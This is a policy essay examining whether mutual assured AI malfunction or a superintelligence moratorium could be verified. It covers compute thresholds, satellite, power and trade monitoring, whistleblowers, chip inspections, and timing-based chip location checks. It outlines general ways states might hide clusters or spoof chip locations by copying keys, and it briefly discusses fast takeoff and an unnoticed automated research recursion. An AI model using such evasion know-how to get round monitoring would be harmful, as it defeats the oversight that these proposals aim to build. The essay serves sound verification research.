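# Can MAIM or an International Superintelligence Moratorium Be Verified?

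## What would each strategy need to verify?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. States may fear that a rival will control it or that nobody will be able to. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Under an international moratorium, they agree to halt development towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, and they check on one another. Either strategy fails if states cannot tell what their rivals are building. Verification refers to the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping the rules, mostly by detecting violations.

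### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which gave MAIM its name, argues that a state watching a rival race ahead in AI has reason to act before the rival's project finishes. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it holds a technology that could speed up all later weapons research and perhaps cancel its opponents' nuclear deterrents.

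Hendrycks and colleagues order MAIM's options by escalation. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. The next are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical strikes, and, as a last resort, threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM is already the default, with or without a treaty, because AI projects are so hard to defend. Missiles can reach any data center above ground. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still sabotage it. On this view, a government that expects any alarmed rival to wreck its project has little reason to start it.

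All of this assumes that the rival can tell when an AI project is a threat. Spies provide some of that information, though critics doubt that they can provide enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. Without some such openness, a nervous state might attack a data center that only runs a consumer app. They also suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative. These inspectors would examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the site was creating destabilizing models.

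### A moratorium on paper

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. This is a good objection to an unverified pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to draft a verified one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In their November 2025 draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states in a halt that could last for decades if necessary. The two countries each assume that the other may cheat.

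The limits in the draft apply mainly to training, in which a developer uses an enormous amount of data to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Running the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, is called inference. Both consist of arithmetic operations, each counted as one FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

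Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and coalition monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let anyone train freely below 10²². The upper limit is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January of that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low out of caution, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

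An outsider cannot see FLOP directly but can look for the AI chips that perform them, which are specialized processors such as the GPUs in data centers. Chips are easier to count than anything else a developer needs. Code and data are easy to copy, and researchers can work anywhere, but chips are expensive physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, the material through which states learned to regulate nuclear technology. The comparison fits the scarcity of chips better than their use, because the same chip can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. An outsider who counts a state's chips can therefore estimate the most computation the state could be doing, but not what the computation is for.

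Under the draft, states would locate existing chips, track new ones, and allow no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is a data-center chip made by Nvidia; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Running 8-bit calculations at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating training costs, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold quite easily, and the cap would mostly just make the upper one slow to reach.

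Limits on chips would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not need permission to train it. A single invention can reduce the requirement faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own.

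The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. States would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the mid-sized training runs that the coalition had approved, since a new algorithm suggests forbidden research. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because ideas, unlike clusters, don't take up space or draw power.

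Inference on existing models stays legal, so monitors would first have to tell whether a cluster was running an old model or training a new one. Whether inference can stay legal also depends on when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, states would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. AI systems have moved closer to that threshold since they wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its models already wrote the large majority of the code it was adding to its codebase.

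### What a state has to see, and how soon

Under a moratorium, inspectors would need to check whether anyone has exceeded an agreed limit. They know the limit in advance, and the state under inspection has consented to some access. If the figures do not add up, they can ask for an explanation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, that states could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

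MAIM has no agreed line, so a state considering sabotage has to judge how close its rival is to a dangerous capability, possibly from outside and against the rival's wishes. Even a perfect count of the rival's chips would not be enough to tell, since nobody can say how much training makes a system dangerous. Mistakes are also more dangerous under MAIM. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless data center, whereas under a moratorium it should lead to an inspection. Missing a real project is worse still, and a rival that doubts anyone is watching closely may go ahead in the hope of not being detected.

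Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is early, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that a violation is very likely to come to light. Under MAIM, the warning must also leave enough time to decide on a response and carry it out before the project succeeds. Timing also matters under a moratorium. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place for permitted uses, and they accept that this shortens the time between a state's decision to break out and a finished superintelligence. If states dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a would-be violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

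The two strategies overlap in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to stabilize the standoff, and Scher and colleagues would let coalition members disrupt a project if diplomacy and sanctions failed. The strategies differ in how much a state can learn if its rival refuses to help.

### Three classes of method

Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of violation, unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. They sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation each requires.

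| Class | Whose cooperation it takes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | None, or very little, from the suspected state | Remote sensing (including satellites), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent | The suspected state, which must admit inspectors | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip makers, under agreed rules on chip design | Location tracking, automatic reports of unauthorized use |

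A state that relies on MAIM can count only on national technical means. It might gain access for inspectors by threatening sabotage, but a rival with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. The parties to a moratorium could use all ten methods, though not all at once. Wasil and colleagues caution that the hardware-dependent methods, which rely on functions built into or attached to the chips (hardware-enabled mechanisms), may need more research and have no track record in practice. They expect no single method to be foolproof but hope that the methods will cover each other's gaps.

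### Four checks

A list of methods does not show when a state has checked enough. Baker and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and ask what a verifier would have to establish. Suppose a government declares that one of its clusters spent March training a weather model. The verifier then has four things to confirm:

1. The declared work took place as stated. The cluster did train this model, with the data and code that the government named.
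2. The declared work obeys the rules. The run was under the size limit, say, or the model passed the required tests.
3. The cluster did nothing else. One approach is compute accounting, which means showing that the declared work used up so much of the cluster's capacity that too little was left for a violation.
4. No other cluster exists. The government has no secret data center and no large, scattered collection of chips.

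A government can pass three of these checks and still cheat on the remaining one. Without an agreement, there may be no declarations for a state practicing MAIM to confirm under the first two checks. It would still need to search for hidden sites and determine what the known ones are for.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually complete all four checks in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The technical methods will probably remain possible to circumvent until engineers have built them and tried hard to defeat them.

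Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. The moratorium in the MIRI draft would require detecting much smaller training runs, since by the arithmetic above, a hundred H100s could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. Baker and colleagues also stress that confirming compliance with a technical rule, such as a cap on training operations, does not show that the rule prevents the danger it was written for.

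### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Some of the pressure to prepare for such an agreement has since come from inside the AI companies. Nolan reports that in late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

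Two months later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the talks concern AI in general despite the name.

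An incident channel is not verification, because each government decides what to report. It could still be useful under MAIM, where a training run that fails by accident may look like sabotage. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue's next round had not taken place by November 17, and it is unclear whether it has since.

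Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and nothing made public commits either of them to inspections or a limit on training. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

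## What can a state learn without entering a rival's data centers?

Until governments agree to inspections, each has to watch its rivals from outside. Even under an agreement, inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so someone still has to look for the others. Satellites, power records and trade data can show that a large data center exists, but they provide little evidence of its purpose. Spies, whistleblowers and staff may be able to reveal it.

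### Buildings, heat and power

A large AI data center is easy to spot because its chips give off so much heat. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organization Epoch AI, explains that the chillers that remove this heat are visible in satellite images, and that researchers can use them to estimate a site's capacity. Epoch AI had mapped 86 sites by September 2026, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. Intelligence agencies presumably have better satellites. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that it also uses building permits and company statements, and a government with a secret project would publish neither.

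Satellite images become unreliable for finding data centers as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller clusters are also physically harder to recognize, because they use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The last column below assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

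| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those at a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the cluster fits in a 12-meter container | Just under 4 months |

A cluster a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find could exceed the MIRI draft's upper limit in under two weeks. The draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is hundreds of times too low to enforce by satellite. Small clusters are less of a problem for MAIM, as long as a bid for superintelligence takes far more chips than they contain.

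Infrared images help somewhat. Wasil and colleagues consider them promising for finding data centers that look like something else, because the heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a working data center may also stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, but they doubt that satellites could tell an AI data center from any other kind. Images also don't show who is using the chips, and AI companies sometimes rent capacity under secret arrangements, according to Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

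A state that tries to hide a site is more likely to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster that large could operate underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably reveal its construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Hiding a site in ordinary industrial buildings would be easier. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. They add that hiding a site costs more and requires more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

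Power use is another clue. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy consumption to make a rough estimate of the operations it performs. A data center's demand is high and steady, unlike that of most commercial buildings, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look similar. A utility can see a 10-megawatt load, but that doesn't prove what the power is used for, and millions of customers have loads of around 100 kilowatts. The records also belong to the rival's utilities, so an outside government would probably have to steal them.

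### Shipments and payments

Trade records can give an earlier warning, because imported chips have to arrive before they can be used. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for a surge of chip imports into a region whose declared data centers don't need that many. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, much as they report suspected money laundering. Neither method would reveal chips that a country makes for itself, and both could miss chips acquired before monitoring began.

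Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most, a limit too high to be very reassuring. A government that knows who owns a chip also may not know where it is.

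### What people know

Spies and hackers can find out what a project is for and how well it is going. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy at most AI companies, where one undisclosed flaw in the staff's phones or chat software would be enough. Spying works without the rival's cooperation and has a good record in arms control. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other countries can't easily check what an agency reports, so a government that sabotaged a data center on secret evidence would struggle to show that it had been right.

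Agencies can also follow researchers, since few people have the skills for frontier work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest collecting information on the professional activities of a rival's scientists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes looking for hiring and chip rentals in financial data, and monitoring published papers, as the IAEA does in nuclear science. If several well-known specialists left for an unidentified employer, that would be a reason to look closer, though it wouldn't show what they were working on.

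A large AI project has many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the workers who built and maintained the data centers. Money can encourage them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Scher, has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They would need it because exposing a government's secret weapons project is much more dangerous than reporting a bank's misconduct.

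Interviews can catch people who meant to reveal nothing, for instance when their accounts conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at sites they visit. Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person meetings, so that an employer could not cut its staff off from the inspectors. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

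All of these methods depend on how many people know about the violation. A government can limit a project to a small group that it vets and keeps under surveillance, and AI that takes over engineering work would shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and maintenance staff.

### Enforcing a ban on research

Limits on chips and training do little to stop forbidden research, because testing a new idea takes little computation. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had come up with about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. An experiment that small could violate the MIRI draft's ban on research while staying below both its 16-chip cap and the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins. Scher knows of no method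 that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

Bigger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in a small test fail at scale. A covert group without enough chips might try to run the larger test on a monitored cluster, where inspectors who reviewed the training code could spot an unpublished method. A group with a large hidden cluster would avoid this check.

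Scher lists 28 mechanisms. For organizations that have declared themselves, he favors automated ones, such as an AI that reviews their code and reports only possible violations. Auditors could also work on site full time, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Neither helps with undeclared projects, for which he expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective. Searches could also turn up a paper trail, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results. He warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression.

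A ban would also deter people from frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level once the work was a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. It seems plausible for companies and their investors, but it is much less useful for predicting effort in a secret government program, whose staff would be under orders to break the agreement.

Covert projects become harder to detect as AI takes over the research. At present, such a project needs both chips and experts, and the experts could reveal it. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the experts' work, chips alone will be enough. Baker and colleagues mention, as a possible remedy, requiring that AI systems used as engineers be trained to report violations, though the people in charge could remove that training.

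### Can a state see enough for MAIM?

Without its rival's consent, a state practicing MAIM must rely mostly on satellites, trade data and spies. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that these are enough and gives four reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja replied to him and other critics a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), published in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits.

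**Chips and data centers are weak proxies for progress.** Better algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and they are harder to observe. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which cost considerably less than US frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers credited this partly to their algorithms. Senior US officials said the model surprised them. By the arithmetic above, 2,000 H100s could have trained it in a little over three weeks, and a cluster that size is well below the satellite limit.

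Hendrycks and Khoja answer only part of this. They repeat that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and add that security at most labs is lax enough for a capable state to access their information. If security were that lax at Chinese labs, US agencies should have been able to warn of DeepSeek-R1, but apparently they did not. Arnold suspects that Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

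**AI may advance faster than rivals can observe.** Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A state that suspected a breakthrough could wait for better information or attack at once. Because each side would know that the other faced the same choice, both would be under pressure to strike first.

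Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without human help. They say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. But a rival would need some of that time to notice that the recursion had begun. It could begin inside existing data centers, without any new construction or shipments that would reveal it.

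**Development is spread over many sites.** Arnold counts at least a dozen labs developing frontier models in the United States, and several more in Europe. The reply about enormous data centers works better here, since a rival has few places to look if a project needs one. But it may not work for long, because advances in distributed computing could let developers do without a central site, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and colleagues propose their AI inspectors partly for that possibility, but Arnold objects that the inspectors don't exist and may arrive too late. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might agree to keep their chips centralized for the sake of stability, which would already be a form of arms control.

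**Spying can itself cause escalation.** An agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it as well. The MAIM escalation ladder classes stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) as covert sabotage rather than espionage, and the victim of a break-in may not be able to tell which has happened. Arnold adds that states might spread false information to seem less advanced than they are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway, even when little is at stake. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

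Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but this only shows that MAIM need not add to the danger. Deterrence still requires states to see what their rivals are doing.

### What a false alarm costs

Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Even a good detector would make many such mistakes if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 1,000 AI projects and that 2% of them, or 20, are dangerous. An alarm catches 90% of the dangerous ones and also sounds for 5% of the rest:

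- Dangerous projects that set off the alarm: 90% of 20 = 18
- Harmless projects that set off the alarm: 5% of 980 = 49
- Share of alarms that are true: 18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

If each alarm leads to an inspection, inspectors make 49 unnecessary visits. If each leads to sabotage, the state attacks 49 harmless projects to stop 18 dangerous ones, and it misses two dangerous ones. Any of the 49 attacks could bring retaliation. Governments would still have a reason to avoid dangerous projects, since these would face a 90% chance of attack and harmless ones only 5%. But a government that had built nothing dangerous could lose dozens of projects, and might decide that restraint had given it little protection.

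A second check would help a lot. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 87% of the projects that both checks flagged would be dangerous. But the state would then catch only 16 of the 20 dangerous projects, and the second check would take time. The mistakes may also not be independent, because a cover story that fools satellite analysts may also fool a spy's informant. With a single check, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for nine in ten alarms to be true.

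The escalation ladder gives a cautious state some protection, because the state can respond to a first alarm with more spying. But a state that expects a fast takeoff may feel that waiting is too risky.

### Red lines that a rival can monitor

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence needs a red line that outsiders can monitor and that a rival must cross to reach the dangerous outcome. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one such line. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment at which a rival crosses it. Waiting until the research is fully automated also leaves hardly any room for error. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has much less information than they do.

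Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The comparison is limited because everyone notices when a power grid fails, even if nobody knows what the response will be, but a rival might never notice that a lab had automated its research.

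Hendrycks and colleagues hope to solve this with inspections that states would demand under threat of sabotage. They prefer AI inspectors because human ones might learn or leak secrets. MIRI considers the plan circular because a state would be threatening to punish violations it can't detect to get the access it needs to detect them. The state would have to threaten something else instead, such as assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't rush to build verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what would make the first threat credible.

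Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also note that security at the leading AI projects would have to be weak enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage it, yet strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the models. A lab could hardly aim for this, since a flaw that lets in a foreign agency may let in criminals too. Agreed inspections would avoid the problem, because a lab could admit inspectors and keep everyone else out.

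MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Outsiders can monitor factories and large data centers far more easily than research. But MAIM would then depend, much as a moratorium would, on knowing how many chips each country has and where they are.

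## Can inspectors find and count the AI chips?

A government that wants to know how many AI chips a rival has can send inspectors to count them, or it can rely on chips that report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe both methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could start almost immediately if governments let them in, but location reports that a hostile state cannot fake need much more engineering.

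### Counting by hand

Under the inspection approach, each government first declares every data center that holds AI chips. A registry lists who owns each chip and where it is, and operators update it whenever they sell, move or scrap one. Inspectors then visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If someone could remove chips between visits, the inspectors also install cameras and watch the exits. Scher and Thiergart suggest gathering the chips in a few large data centers so that inspectors have fewer exits to watch. Owners could still use their chips remotely.

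States have accepted this kind of scrutiny before. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the work compares the visits to those under START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Each side listed its missiles and let the other inspect them, and American inspectors spent years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, watching what came out. An AI chip is far easier to carry away than a missile, so inspectors at a data center would have to check bags as well as trucks.

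The IAEA tracks nuclear material at civilian sites with seals, cameras and regular accounting. It aims to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, go missing. Chip inspectors would need a similar threshold, because the amount of checking depends on the smallest number of missing chips that would matter.

Suppose a share *m* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each chip they check is present with probability 1 − *m*, so the chance that all *n* are present is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a government that has declared a million H100s. Its last column again assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

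| Missing chips | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 60 | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 | Just under 4 months |

The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of chips missing, so detecting a share one-tenth as large takes ten times as many checks. Even 30,000 checks are feasible for a treaty of this importance. Twenty inspectors spending five minutes on each check would finish in about three weeks.

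Preventing operators from cheating on the sample is harder. An operator with a week's notice could fill the gaps with chips borrowed from another site. Inspectors would have to arrive at short notice, visit several sites at once, and confirm each chip's identity, not just that its slot is full. A gap alone also proves little, since chips burn out and operators replace them. The registry has to track broken chips too, or an operator could report a working chip as scrap. Sampling also covers only the chips a government has declared, so a government that left 10,000 chips off its list would still pass every check.

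### Starting at the factory

To find undeclared chips, inspectors could search for secret data centers or track every chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. A missing chip is hard to find because it emits no radiation and looks like any other computer equipment from a distance. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips but wouldn't rely on it, partly because a cheating government could spread its chips over many smaller sites.

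The supply of new chips is much easier to watch. When Scher and Thiergart were writing, fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips there, then follow them to the companies that package them and build them into servers, and then to the data centers. A secret factory would be hard to equip, because the most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Scher and Thiergart think tracking such equipment could prevent covert production for years.

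Counting chips at the factory is not enough if buyers lie about who the chips are for. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A factory inspector would have counted those chips correctly but entered the wrong owner in the registry. Someone therefore has to check the buyers, and keep checking after delivery.

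### Chips that report where they are

Remote location checks would save inspectors many of those visits. GPS is no use for this, because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Researchers propose measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the message and times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

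distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's signal in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away, since the time covers the trip there and back. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

Signals travel about a third slower in optical fiber, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. But a cautious verifier would use the full speed of light, in case a cheater had a faster link. Every millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer adds 150 km to the limit. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so a slow network may prevent an honest operator from proving that its chips are in the right country. More landmark servers can help narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

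The timing shows only that something nearby has answered. To let the server identify the chip, each chip holds its own secret number, called a private key. The server sends a new random number each time, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against a public record for that chip. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could not pass this check by forwarding the message to a chip in Shanghai, because the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds. But if someone had copied the chip's key onto that computer, the computer could answer at once, and the chip would appear to be in Malaysia.

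The method is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the key. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart could not tell how well Nvidia had secured it, and they doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by the most capable states. MIRI wrote in 2026 that chip makers still do not design their security to stop such attacks from extracting a key. One remedy is FlexHEG, a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open the enclosure. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not left itself a backdoor.

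Precision is the other limitation. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. Under a moratorium, however, both the United States and China would have many legal chips on their own soil. Inspectors would want to know whether a chip had moved from a monitored data center to a warehouse across town, which they could not determine from reply times.

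### From a think tank to Congress

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed building secure mechanisms into AI chips that could report or restrict how people use them. A chip might, for example, need a license that a regulator periodically renews. They noted that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary features, such as the one that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorized apps, but that companies had not hardened these features against a determined government. They therefore recommended introducing the mechanisms in stages, beginning with uses where the owner has little reason to tamper.

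IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found that timing a chip's replies was the most promising way to verify its location, and recommended combining this method with a central registry of chips. Developers have since demonstrated the method on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026).

US lawmakers took up chip tracking to stop smuggling, not to verify a treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).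 Both may be partly right, because timing a chip's reply is easy, but nobody has shown that the result would be reliable if a state tried to fake it.

The bill is close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text or voted.

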